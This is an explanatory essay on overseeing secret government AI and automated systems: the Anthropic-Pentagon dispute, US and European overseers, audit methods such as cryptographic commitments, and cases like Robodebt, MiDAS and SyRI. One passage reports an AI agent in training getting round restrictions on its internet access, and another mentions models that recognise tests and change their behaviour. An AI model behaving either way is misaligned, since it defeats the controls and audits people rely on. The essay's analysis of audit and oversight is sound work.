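The argument from knowledge supports Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons better than its limit on surveillance. Anthropic trained Claude, so it is well placed to answer the engineering question of whether Claude can tell a soldier from a farmer. But Congress ought to decide whether the government should be able to assemble a file on every American from purchased data, because that is a political question. Anthropic did raise one technical point about surveillance, the risk of collecting more than the user intended, but its larger complaint was that the law had fallen behind. A private contract is a poor remedy for that, especially when the company can't see whether its customer obeys it.

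The Pentagon can avoid a supplier's veto by buying from someone else, and both courts agree that it may. A harder problem arises when a supplier discovers a serious fault in a model the government already relies on. The contract could require the supplier to say in writing which tasks the model does badly, and allow a named senior official to override the warning, with a copy to the inspector general. The government would still make the decision, and an auditor would have a written record. An "any lawful use" clause neither rules this out nor requires it.

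### How dependence delays a shutdown

Michael's memo called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat", yet the Pentagon allowed months for its removal. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered all parts of the department to remove Anthropic's products, including Claude, within 180 days, by 1 September.

Civilian agencies had moved much faster. The General Services Administration announced it would immediately suspend Claude on its shared AI platform, the government's personnel office blocked access, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. Department of Homeland Security leaders ordered firewall blocks. These measures work when staff reach a model through a website or a shared platform, but less well when contractors have built the model into other products, as some had for the Pentagon. Somebody has to find each of those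 products, choose a replacement, and test it before people depend on it.

Amodei had repeatedly offered Anthropic's help in moving the Pentagon to another supplier. In court, the company pointed to the contradiction in banning other contractors from using Claude while requiring Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months. The Pentagon could fairly reply that removing a tool during a war may do more harm than keeping it for a while. But officials could make the same argument for keeping almost any faulty system that people rely on.

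In late September, after the 180 days had run out, Mondaq described 30 September as the Pentagon's deadline for ending all activity involving Anthropic. Mondaq also says contractors don't have to remove Claude until a contracting officer tells them to in writing, so the ban takes effect one contract at a time. Steptoe reported on 19 October that the Pentagon had still not posted the formal exclusion order it needs to apply the ban broadly. Some officials wanted more of Anthropic's technology, and news reports cited by Lin said that in April the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying the company's newer model, Mythos.

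Officials could have avoided part of the delay by assessing each use of Claude and ending the most dangerous uses first. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Hegseth could prefer a "clean break" to the cost and uncertainty of a system-by-system review. Such a review would have produced a list of where the Pentagon was using Claude and for what, which an auditor would ask for first.

If the border agency's model led officers to hold twenty innocent people a day, the same 180-day removal period would add 3,600 detentions after the agency had decided to stop using it. The agency could shorten that period by keeping a second model tested and ready, or by making sure officers could still do the work without a model. OMB's memorandum on buying AI directs agencies to guard against dependence on a single supplier, but it exempts national security systems.

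Being able to switch suppliers quickly helps an agency stop using a bad model, but it equally helps an agency carry on after its supplier has objected, as the Israeli unit's reported move away from Microsoft suggests.

A supplier's own safety problems could interrupt a government system too. In September 2026, after an agent in training got round restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI said it would pause training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use" (running models that can operate other software) for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. The quoted statement doesn't mention government customers, so it is unclear whether the pause affected any of them. If it did, officials lost a tool through a decision they hadn't made, which is what the Pentagon said it feared from Anthropic. A similar pause by Anthropic could not have stopped a copy of Claude already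 running on a classified network.

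## Which overseers can see secret systems, and what they can order

Once a model runs on a classified network, its supplier may no longer be able to monitor it, but official overseers can still examine it. The inspectors general of the Pentagon and the NSA evaluated the NSA's AI in 2022, for example, though the public couldn't read the result. However, few overseers can examine classified systems, officials can block some of these overseers, and most can only recommend changes.

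The table compares five US overseers. They include the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, a panel of federal judges who approve intelligence surveillance in secret, and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a five-seat agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes.

| Overseer | What it may see | What it may order | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector general | Its agency's records, and contractors' documents by subpoena | Nothing | At the Pentagon and some other agencies, the head of the agency |
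| GAO | Most agency records, but much less about intelligence | Nothing | Intelligence agencies, for their core work |
| Congressional committees | What agencies report or hand over, which for some programmes goes only to a few leaders | Nothing alone, though Congress can ban or defund a system by statute | The president, by vetoing the statute |
| Surveillance court | What the government files with it | Changes to surveillance, or an end to it | A higher court, on appeal |
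| Privacy board | Records of counterterrorism programmes, except covert actions | Nothing | The president, by dismissing members |

### Inspectors general

Inspectors general can come closest to a full audit. They have a legal right to their agency's records, classified or not, and can subpoena documents from its contractors. The border agency's inspector general could therefore demand the supplier's test results even if the contract never mentioned them.

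Inspectors general cannot switch off an agency's AI model, because the Inspector General Act bars agencies from giving them any part in running programmes. The rule ensures that they never have to audit their own decisions. They can make recommendations and track whether managers follow them. If they find a "particularly serious or flagrant" problem, they can report it to the head of the agency, who must send the report to Congress within seven days.

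The Pentagon's inspector general has audited how the department's central AI office governs and buys AI. The public can read a redacted version of the report, *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office*. It lists one recommendation as closed, meaning the inspector general had verified the correction, and another as resolved, meaning only that managers had agreed to act or proposed a suitable fix.

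The defence secretary can stop such an audit. Section 408 of title 5 puts the Pentagon's inspector general under his "authority, direction, and control" when her work requires information about sensitive operational plans, intelligence, counterintelligence, or other matters whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security. He may forbid her to start or complete an audit or issue a subpoena if he decides national security requires it. She then has 30 days to tell the relevant committees of Congress, and he has another 30 to give them his reasons. The CIA director and the secretary of homeland security, whose department includes the US border agency, have similar powers.

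This power has sensible uses, since auditors who interviewed officers a week before a raid could reveal the plan. But that reason no longer applies once the raid is over, and it hardly applies to counting a ranking model's mistakes in last year's records. Section 408 sets no time limit, so a secretary could block even that count indefinitely. The main safeguard is the notice to Congress, which helps only if the committees act on it.

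### GAO and Congress

GAO can sue an agency that withholds records, but not over activities the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. Intelligence agencies long used this exception to refuse GAO's auditors. In 2014, the director of national intelligence issued a directive telling them to cooperate more. At a Senate hearing that year, GAO's Timothy DiNapoli said the directive established a "presumption of cooperation" and prevented the "categorical denial of information", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *GAO Oversight of Intelligence Community Contractors* (2016).

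The directive still generally keeps GAO from reviewing core intelligence work, such as collection operations and analysis. GAO could probably audit how an intelligence agency manages its AI contractors, but not how a model selects which intercepted calls an analyst should read.

The law requires intelligence agencies to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed". For the Pentagon's special access programs, section 119 of title 10 requires an annual report to the armed services and appropriations committees, and 30 days' notice before a new program starts. The secretary may leave information out of the report if including it would harm national security, but must then give it to the chair and the senior minority-party member of each committee, about a dozen people at most. Few of their staff are allowed to know about the program, and they can't debate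 it with the colleagues who vote on its budget. Probably none of them would check an AI model's error rate.

Congress could stop any of these systems by passing a law, but a committee can't do so alone. In 2003 Congress cut off funding for Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon data-mining project, but a classified annex let some of the research continue elsewhere. The public may therefore not know which work a shutdown vote has ended.

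### The surveillance court and the privacy board

The surveillance court has the clearest power to order a halt. When the government targets foreigners abroad through American communications companies, the court reviews the rules for choosing targets and handling the information collected. If it finds the rules unlawful, it can order the government to correct them within 30 days or stop the surveillance.

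In 2011 Judge John Bates found that the NSA was collecting tens of thousands of purely domestic communications a year, and that its rules for handling them violated the Constitution. The NSA changed the rules, and Bates approved the new ones the following month. He learned of the problem only because the government disclosed it. He complained that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had admitted substantially misrepresenting the scope of a major collection programme.

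The court has no inspectors to send into the NSA, and it usually hears only the government's side, though it can appoint outside experts, including technical ones. If the NSA used a model to choose targets under these rules, the court could ask how the model worked and refuse approval if it didn't get a good answer. But it has no authority over a model that ranks travellers or guides missiles.

The privacy board can see more but has less power. It may read classified records on almost any federal counterterrorism programme, though in 2015 Congress barred it from access to information about covert actions. It issues reports and advice, including a 2014 report on the NSA's collection of telephone records. Its remit would cover a ranking model used to find terrorists at the border, but probably not one used only to find smugglers.

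### What GAO found at the Pentagon

On 14 October 2026 GAO published a review of "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's name for its efforts to make AI safe and trustworthy. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the department adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020, and its deputy secretary set out six tenets in a 2021 memo. A 2022 plan divided the work into 64 "lines of effort". The tenets encourage oversight across the department, verification and real-time monitoring, but are not binding. "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day," said Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*.

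GAO surveyed ten parts of the department between 12 June and 14 August 2025 and asked each about one AI project, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The projects included tools that identify targets, process surveillance and help with tactical decisions. The answers were mixed:

- Six offices had identified risks in using their project in operations, and four had not.
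- Four said that none of their project's requirements matched the Responsible AI tenets.
- Seven said that someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know.
- All ten had taken at least one step to apply the tenet on governance. Nine had established oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to, and seven had taken steps to set up oversight activities.

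The other four offices may be more worrying than the six that found risks. A team that looks carefully for risks in a targeting system will usually find some, so those four may not have looked as hard. The uncertainty about monitoring is a clearer problem. Czyz pointed out that some of the projects were at an early stage, so those offices may still arrange monitoring. If they don't, the military could keep using a failing system because nobody is counting its failures.

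The Responsible AI Division, the office meant to help these teams, received permission to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three of the posts by February 2026. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest during a restructuring. Military Times reported that 29 of the 64 lines of effort were still incomplete as of April 2026.

The division also runs the Responsible AI Working Council, where different parts of the department are meant to solve problems together. The council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 because the division was busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI. Officials in four parts of the department said more collaboration could have eased difficulties they had during that time. The council could, for example, help the department interpret the Responsible AI guidance more consistently, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges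 Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*.

The division's parent, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, used to report to the deputy secretary. Since August 2025 it has reported to the under secretary for research and engineering, the post Emil Michael held when he negotiated with Anthropic. The same official supervises both the department's push to adopt AI quickly and its main office for responsible use. This may help the office advise new projects early, but it makes the office less independent if it tries to delay one.

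GAO recommended that the office write a charter for the council, setting out members' duties and how often they meet, and address the division's staffing needs. The Pentagon agreed to both, but a GAO representative told the reporter of the KJZZ story that it had carried out neither by 22 October. GAO also suggested that Congress order the department to act on two older recommendations: to define which organisations are responsible for working together on AI, and to make someone responsible for identifying the department's AI workforce, with a timetable.

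In August 2024 the Pentagon said it would assign codes to AI jobs by September 2026, which would let it count the people who do them. A year later, GAO recorded that the department had provided no further information. GAO can't order the department to act, but it can keep a recommendation open for years and then ask Congress for help.

### What the review can't show

GAO cautioned that ten projects can't show how common these problems are across the department. The survey covered less than 3% of the 378 AI uses officials had counted by February 2026, and they thought the true number was higher.

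The survey's answers also came from people describing their own projects. An official can report that her team has a monitoring plan, but finding out how often a target-recognition model mistakes a tractor for a tank requires tests and operational records. A survey like this is near the bottom of the scale of assurance that Brundage and colleagues propose.

A published review may miss the most secret systems. In 2022, GAO found that the Pentagon's AI inventory excluded classified activities. GAO acknowledged that the public version of its review also left out information the department considered sensitive.

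The survey is also somewhat out of date. The ten offices answered it before January 2026, when Defense Secretary Hegseth issued a strategy that put speed first. Under that strategy, Responsible AI means using models without usage policies that limit lawful military work. In a speech that month, Hegseth said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". GAO updated its project summaries to March 2026, but officials' attitudes to oversight may have changed since they answered the survey.

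### Dismissals and staff cuts

In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's, Robert Storch. Federal law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing an inspector general, but Trump gave neither. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but declined to reinstate the eight inspectors general who had sued, because Trump could give notice and dismiss them again a month later.

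Their offices kept their staff and legal powers, so audits could continue. But an inspector general who has seen this happen may hesitate to criticise a programme the president likes. That effect would be hard to measure, because offices don't publish lists of the audits they chose not to start.

Trump also dismissed the privacy board's three Democratic members in January 2025. That left one member, and the board needs three for a quorum. A judge found two of the dismissals unlawful that May, but an appeals court suspended the ruling in July. Without a quorum, the board's staff can continue some work, but the board cannot open new investigations or issue reports in its own name.

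The Pentagon's testing office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, lost much of its staff. The office judges whether weapons work in realistic conditions, independently of the teams that develop them. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30 and its contractor support ended within seven days, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. He expected the change to save $300 million a year and said it would make the armed forces more lethal and efficient. The office issued six rounds of layoff notices between June and October, and in November a temporary spending law paused layoffs across the government. The office's staffing has partly recovered.

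AI needs a good deal of testing, because a new version of a model can behave differently from the last. A smaller testing office might remove duplicated work, and a faster programme can get a useful weapon to soldiers sooner, but the remaining testers may struggle to keep up if the Pentagon installs new models every few months.

On 21 September 2026 three Democratic senators, Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons, wrote that they had "growing concern" that agencies were putting adoption and experimentation ahead of effective governance, according to Military Times. Don Bacon, a Republican representative, raised a similar concern at a hearing in May 2025, saying that the Pentagon often had "too little clarity in who is responsible for what". The defence and intelligence bills for 2027 are an obvious place for Congress to turn GAO's recommendations into orders.

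### Approval before a weapon exists

Most of these overseers examine a system after the government has built it. Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy last revised in January 2023, requires earlier approval for some autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve such a weapon before formal development begins. A second review follows before the military fields the weapon, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering.

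The reviewers check, among other things, that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", that developers have tested the weapon under realistic conditions, and that lawyers have reviewed it. Some systems, such as a ship's supervised defences against incoming missiles, don't need this senior approval because a crew may have only seconds to respond.

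The deputy secretary can waive the senior review for an "urgent military need", but not the legal review. A waiver makes sense if soldiers are dying for lack of a well-tested weapon. It is harder to justify if the urgency comes from a general race to adopt AI, since that reason could apply to almost every new weapon. A law passed in December 2024 requires the Pentagon to report to Congress each year until 2029 on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys, giving the committees some chance to question individual decisions.

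The directive gives nobody outside the Pentagon a vote. It also doesn't cover systems that only recommend targets, because a person still decides whether to fire. If that person has 20 seconds to consider each recommendation, the model's error rate may matter more than whether a person or the system fires.

### British and Dutch reviewers

In the United Kingdom, judges can refuse some intelligence operations before they start. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister signs a warrant for interception, hacking or bulk data collection, and a judicial commissioner, who is a current or former senior judge, must normally approve it before anyone can use it. The commissioner reviews the minister's conclusion that the operation is necessary and proportionate. If the commissioner refuses, the minister can ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who leads the judicial commissioners and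 whose refusal is final, to reconsider. An urgent warrant can take effect at once, but it lapses unless a commissioner approves it within three working days.

British intelligence agencies also need warrants to keep large datasets about people, most of whom are of no interest to them, and these datasets can be used to train AI models. A 2024 law loosened the rules for data in which people have little or no reasonable expectation of privacy. Commissioners now approve categories of such data, and the agencies can then add datasets to an approved category themselves. The agencies had argued that the older process slowed their work, including the training of AI models.

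The Netherlands has a separate committee for advance approval, the TIB, with three members, at least two of them experienced judges. When a minister gives an intelligence service permission to hack or intercept, the TIB checks whether the permission is lawful, and the service can't proceed if the TIB rejects it. Dutch law also requires approval when a service uses automated analysis of metadata (such as who called whom and when) from bulk interception to identify people or organisations. In these cases the TIB can refuse the use of an algorithm as well as the collection of data for it.

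A second Dutch body, the CTIVD, inspects operations during and after they run, with direct access to the services' computer systems. The services had complained that advance approval was too slow for pursuing foreign hackers, who can switch servers in hours. A temporary law that took effect in July 2024 moved some checks in such cases from the TIB to the CTIVD, and let the CTIVD order the services to stop an operation and destroy data. The services can appeal to the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court.

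Advance approval prevents harm, but reviewers must judge an operation from a written plan. Inspectors who arrive later can examine what happened, but may be too late to help the people already affected. The Dutch arrangement is attractive for AI because it uses both, so a reviewer could reject a model with an unlawful purpose and an inspector could stop one that turned out to make too many mistakes.

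Neither country has solved the problem of the traveller-ranking model. A warrant authorises an agency to collect or use data, but it doesn't establish how accurately a model interprets that data. If the model used only ordinary travel records, the agency might not need a warrant. British commissioners also refuse few applications, perhaps because agencies prepare them carefully in expectation of scrutiny, or because commissioners defer too much. The number of refusals alone can't show which explanation is right.

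### How to audit a system without publishing it

An auditor can examine a secret system without making its secrets public. The agency could give an outside auditor a clearance and let her test the system on the agency's computers in a secure facility. She would leave her phone outside and take away only a report that officials had checked for classified details.

Since 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration, a US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, has tested Anthropic's models for dangerous nuclear knowledge in a classified environment. The agency can use secret questions without giving them to the company. This is good evidence that models can be seriously tested in a secure facility. But the government was testing a company's product, and an audit of the border model would require it to let someone else examine its own conduct.

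Access to an agency's model today doesn't prove which rule the agency applied last spring. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey, Barocas and colleagues, 2017) proposes solving this with cryptographic commitments, which work like sealed envelopes. The agency can't change what is inside, and nobody else can read it until the agency opens the envelope.

To make one, the agency takes the file it wants to commit to, *m*, and adds a long random number, *r*. It then runs both through a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short string of characters:

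*C* = *H*(*m*, *r*)

The agency publishes the string *C* or deposits it with a court. Later it can show *m* and *r* to a judge, who repeats the calculation and checks that she gets *C*. It is practically impossible for the agency to produce a different file that gives the same string. The random number protects secrets that are easy to guess. If the agency hashed a whole-number threshold between 0 and 100 without it, a smuggler could hash all 101 possibilities and see which one matched.

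Suppose that on 1 March the border agency commits to its model, its instructions and a rule that officers detain anyone who scores 85 or more. Every evening it also commits to the day's travel records and scores. On 14 March officers detain a traveller who scored 78. She sues, and the agency claims that the threshold was 75. The judge checks the files in private and finds that only the version with a threshold of 85 produces the commitment string from 1 March. The judge can then rule publicly that officers broke the agency's own rule, without revealing either number.

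The commitment doesn't show whether the rule was any good, so a cleared auditor tests the model in the secure facility. First she confirms that her copy matches the commitment. The model flagged 12,000 travellers last year. She picks 400 at random, reads their files, and finds that in 372 cases, or 93%, officers had the wrong person or found no threat. The margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points, so the rate for the whole year is probably between 90.5% and 95.5%.

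She then creates 500 fictional travellers with the same travel histories. Half have names that resemble one on the watch list. The model flags 40 of those 250 (16%) and 5 of the other 250 (2%). Since the groups otherwise match, the similar names are the likely cause. Her public report gives the false alarm rate and describes the problem with names. She puts the threshold, the watch list and the test cases in a classified annex for the inspector general and the committees.

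Kroll and colleagues also describe zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a score came from the committed model and records without revealing either, even to a judge. These proofs are harder to produce for large models. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang produced one for a language model with 13 billion parameters in less than 15 minutes. That would be far too slow for checking every passenger in an airport queue, but it might be practical for one disputed detention. A court does not need such a proof if it trusts a judge or cleared expert to see the files.

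The government's main objection to outside auditors is that each extra person who knows a secret could leak it. That risk is a good reason to use only a few auditors and have them work inside the facility. But agencies already accept the same risk from the contractors who build and maintain these systems, and auditors are not obviously more dangerous than those contractors.

Critics of the government worry instead that the executive branch decides who gets a clearance and can revoke it. An agency could pick an auditor who seldom finds fault. In 2025 President Trump ordered officials to suspend the clearances of lawyers at firms he had criticised, although judges struck down several of those orders. Congress could reduce this risk by having GAO or a court choose the auditor, and by requiring the agency to justify to the committees any refusal of a clearance.

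Commitments can't detect a false record that someone entered before the agency sealed it, or a second, unofficial model that officers consult instead. The auditor would need to compare some of the sealed records with independent evidence, such as airport logs and interviews with detained travellers. Using real cases also helps with models that recognise tests and change their behaviour, because the auditor can examine what the model did before it had any sign of an audit.

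An agency could still accept the auditor's figures and keep using the model. Congress could prevent this by making permission to run a high-impact system expire each year unless the auditor found that the system met a fixed standard. A model might then lose its permission automatically if 93% of the people detained because of it were the wrong people. Officials would need a way to keep a system running in an emergency, but Congress could require them to renew that exception in writing every 30 days and send a copy to the committees.

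## Cases of opaque government systems, and what ended them

None of the seven systems below needed to pass an outside audit to keep running. Four were civilian systems that accused people of owing money, flagged them for possible fraud or scored their work. The other three were a terrorist watchlist, a database of telephone records and a military targeting system. Only the targeting system clearly used machine learning, so these cases are better evidence about secrecy than about AI.

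### Robodebt and MiDAS

Between July 2015 and November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services used an automated process, now known as Robodebt, to recover welfare payments it thought people had wrongly received. The process used a simple rule, not AI. It spread a person's annual income from tax records evenly over the year and compared the fortnightly average with what they had reported. If the average was higher and they couldn't explain the difference, the department demanded money.

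Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and then lost her job. She claimed benefits for the other 13 fortnights and truthfully reported no income. Averaging spread her pay evenly across the year, at A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appeared to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits.

The department unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). By the end of 2016 the public was already criticising the averaging, which the government's own lawyers had doubted from the start. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A paper that ministers received in February 2015 said legislation would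 be needed. The proposal that cabinet approved the next month said it would not and did not mention averaging. Legal advice and cabinet papers are normally confidential, so outsiders could not see the lawyers' warning or that the proposal had left it out.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, opened an inquiry in early 2017 and concluded that April that the scheme was operating lawfully. It ran for another two and a half years. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a senior official at the Department of Social Services had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the inquiry. It also found that an official at the Department of Human Services had misled colleagues preparing the cabinet proposal. The commission cleared four other people. It didn't refer either official for prosecution, because their key admissions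 to it were not admissible in a criminal court.

The tribunal that heard welfare appeals rejected averaging many times. But it didn't routinely publish its first-level decisions, so the department could lose one case and keep collecting from everyone else. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the department dropped the debt after receiving legal advice, avoiding a ruling on whether averaging was lawful, according to InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022).

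In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior courtroom lawyer, advised that parts of the averaging process broke the law. In November the government stopped raising debts solely from averages, and later that month it conceded the case of a second challenger, Deanna Amato.

Other victims brought a class action, which the government settled in 2021 for about A$112 million. A royal commission, an inquiry that can compel people to testify and produce documents, then published thousands of documents, many of which the victims' lawyers had never seen. The documents supported a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. The preface to the commission's report, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis.

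In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation, and the court approved the deal on 23 June 2026. *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (Garbutt-Young) reports that about 125,000 registered claimants will share the money. The new sum is more than four times the first settlement. Some of the increase may reflect the wider group it covers, but the first settlement was probably much too low because the government still held the best evidence.

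The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommended that agencies let independent experts examine their algorithms, and that the government consider giving a public body the power to audit automated decisions. It also recommended legally requiring officials to help the Ombudsman and ending the blanket exemption of cabinet documents from freedom of information requests. The government refused to repeal that exemption.

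Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake with MiDAS, software it launched in October 2013. MiDAS compared workers' claims with employers' records and could spread someone's pay evenly across three months. A man who worked in January and claimed benefits in March could therefore seem to have been working while he claimed. The software sent him a questionnaire, often to an online account he no longer checked. If he didn't answer within about ten days, it could classify his claim as fraud with no human involved. The agency then demanded the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times their value, and took the money from wages and tax refunds.

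MiDAS followed rules that people had written, so it was not AI in the sense of a program that learns from data. It was not classified, but the accused received notices that did not explain what they had allegedly done wrong. Lawyers sued in federal court in April 2015, and local reporters interviewed people the agency had accused. By that autumn, the agency had stopped using the software alone to decide fraud cases.

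The error rate became known only when the agency reviewed its old cases. In a first batch of 22,427 cases that the software had decided alone, it found no fraud in 93%. By August 2017 it had reviewed 40,195 such cases and put the error rate at 85%. In another 22,589 cases, where staff had played some part, the rate was 44%. The two groups together included about 44,000 wrong accusations. Human involvement was a poor safeguard, since those decisions were still wrong almost half the time. The lower rate doesn't prove that the staff helped, because their cases may have been different to begin with.

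The agency seized Grant Bauserman's tax refunds before clearing him, and he sued in September 2015. The state argued that he had sued too late and that he couldn't claim money for a violation of Michigan's constitution. The Michigan Supreme Court rejected the first argument in 2019 and the second, by four votes to three, in 2022. A month before the 2022 ruling, the U.S. Supreme Court had refused to allow a comparable claim by Robert Boule against a border agent. Michigan agreed to pay $20 million in October 2022.

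A competent outsider with access to the rule and a few dozen files could have found the flaw in either system in an afternoon.

### SyRI and the Houston teachers' scores

The Dutch government kept even the rule secret. SyRI ("system risk indication") was a legal instrument for finding welfare and tax fraud, with a statutory basis from 2014. Government bodies could ask the social affairs minister to link their records on a neighbourhood, drawing on 17 categories of data, including work, tax, housing and benefits. A risk model then gave points for suspicious patterns, and more points for rarer ones. If someone scored above a cut-off and officials couldn't explain the pattern, the ministry sent a "risk report" on that person to the bodies involved. The bodies could use the report for up to 20 months, and nobody had to tell the person that it existed.

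The number of people whose records SyRI searched is not public. One project, in Capelle aan den IJssel, near Rotterdam, produced 137 risk reports, according to a government answer in the *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen* (2018), the Dutch lower house's record of written questions. The government refused to publish SyRI's data sources and methods because fraudsters could adapt their behaviour. It also said that it could no longer fully reconstruct the Capelle project because it had destroyed the data, as the law required. Destroying the data protected residents' privacy, but it also removed the evidence an auditor would need to check whether the model had flagged the right people.

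The ministry was slow to publish its own evaluation too. It finished the evaluation in March 2018 and published it in June 2019, according to a later government answer recorded by the Tweede Kamer. A member of parliament asked whether it was a coincidence that this was the day before de Volkskrant ran a story on SyRI. The newspaper found that SyRI had detected no new fraud. AlgorithmWatch's *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned* reports that municipalities had carried out only two of the five projects they requested. Rotterdam's mayor stopped the city's project that summer, according to DutchNews.nl (2020).

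Civil rights groups and a trade union federation had meanwhile taken the state to court. They argued that SyRI used deep learning, a form of AI, while the state said it used a "simple decision tree". The Hague District Court said in *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) that it couldn't check this description because the state had not disclosed the model. The court assumed that SyRI did not use deep learning at the time, but noted that the law would have allowed it. On the available evidence, SyRI was probably a set of scoring rules, though no outsider has confirmed this.

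The state lost partly because of its secrecy. The judges accepted that fraud was a serious problem and that linking records could be a legitimate way to fight it. But nobody could verify how the model chose people, so the judges could not tell whether it discriminated against poor or immigrant residents, and the government had used it only in "problem" districts. On 5 February 2020, they ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life and was not binding on the groups that sued or the people they represented.

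In the American state secrets cases, by contrast, missing evidence usually hurts the person suing. The comparison is imperfect because SyRI concerned welfare fraud, and the Dutch judges distinguished it from national security surveillance. But it shows that a court can hold missing evidence against the government without forcing it to reveal anything, as the judges refused to order the state to disclose the risk model.

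The government announced in April 2020 that it would not appeal the ruling, according to ESCR-Net (2020). But the practice may have continued after the ruling. Lighthouse Reports' *The Algorithm Addiction* describes documents, obtained through a records request, about later projects in dozens of low-income neighbourhoods. Several agencies again pooled data to look for fraud, and their risk indicators included being a single mother who had a baby while on welfare. Legal experts who read the documents, including members of the group that had sued, considered the projects a slightly adapted version of SyRI. These experts were not neutral, but the minister took the findings seriously enough to announce an external review.

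The Houston school district didn't know how its own teacher-scoring system worked. From about 2011 to 2016 it rated teachers partly on their students' test results, using a statistical model called EVAAS. The model estimated how much each teacher had improved her students' scores compared with what their earlier results predicted. Like the Allegheny child-welfare formula, it learned from data, so it counts as AI only in a broad sense. The software company SAS ran the model and treated it as a trade secret. The district employed about 12,000 teachers and could use a low score as grounds for dismissal. By 2012 it aimed to remove 85% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

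A teachers' union and several teachers sued in 2014. Under a court confidentiality order, their expert saw far more of the computer code than any individual teacher could, but still couldn't reproduce the scores. The district admitted that it didn't check the scores itself. Each teacher's score depended on other teachers' scores, and the district told teachers that it wouldn't correct an error because that would mean recalculating everyone's.

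In May 2017 a federal judge, Stephen Smith, let the teachers' main claim go to trial. He held that they might have been denied due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure, because they had no meaningful way to check scores that could get them fired. He did not think SAS had to publish its formula. If a public body makes such decisions with a secret algorithm, he wrote, the remedy is "to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact".

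The district had already let its contract with SAS lapse in 2016, during the case. In the settlement of October 2017 it promised not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they couldn't verify, and it paid $237,000 towards the union's legal costs. Like the Dutch judges, Smith questioned the decision to rely on a secret system and did not order the supplier or the state to disclose how it worked. This approach is useful for AI because an agency may be unable to explain its supplier's model even if it wants to.

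### The No Fly List

The US terrorist watchlist is a database, not AI. Officials nominate people they reasonably suspect of links to terrorism, and a centre run by the FBI decides whether to add them. In June 2017 it contained about 1.16 million people, of whom about 4,600 were US citizens or permanent residents. The No Fly List, which is part of the watchlist, had about 81,000 names, fewer than 1,000 of them American, according to figures Senator Dianne Feinstein released in 2016.

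For years the government would neither confirm nor deny that any particular person was on either list. A passenger turned away at the airport could write to the Department of Homeland Security, which replied that it had reviewed her case and made any necessary corrections. The reply did not say whether she was on a list, why, or whether she could now fly.

The best-documented mistake led police to handcuff Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, at San Francisco airport in January 2005. She sued the following year. The government claimed the state secrets privilege over much of the evidence, but the case reached trial in 2013, after about eight years of litigation. An FBI agent then admitted that he had misread a form and ticked the wrong boxes, an error that a colleague could have caught by reading the form.

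The watchlist did have official auditors. In 2009 the Justice Department's inspector general reported that the FBI had kept almost 24,000 people on it because of outdated or irrelevant information, and had been slow to add some real suspects. The audit examined the quality of the records but didn't give people on the list a way to find out that they were on it.

Lawsuits brought that about. In *Latif v. Holder*, which began in 2010, thirteen Americans and permanent residents, several of them military veterans, challenged the complaints procedure. Judge Anna Brown ruled in June 2014 that the procedure was unconstitutional because it gave them no notice and no real chance to clear their names. The government then told seven of the thirteen that they were not on the No Fly List. It also changed the procedure so that Americans who are refused boarding can learn whether they are on the list and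 sometimes receive an unclassified summary of the reasons. An appeals court accepted the new procedure in 2019, although the government can still withhold the most important evidence.

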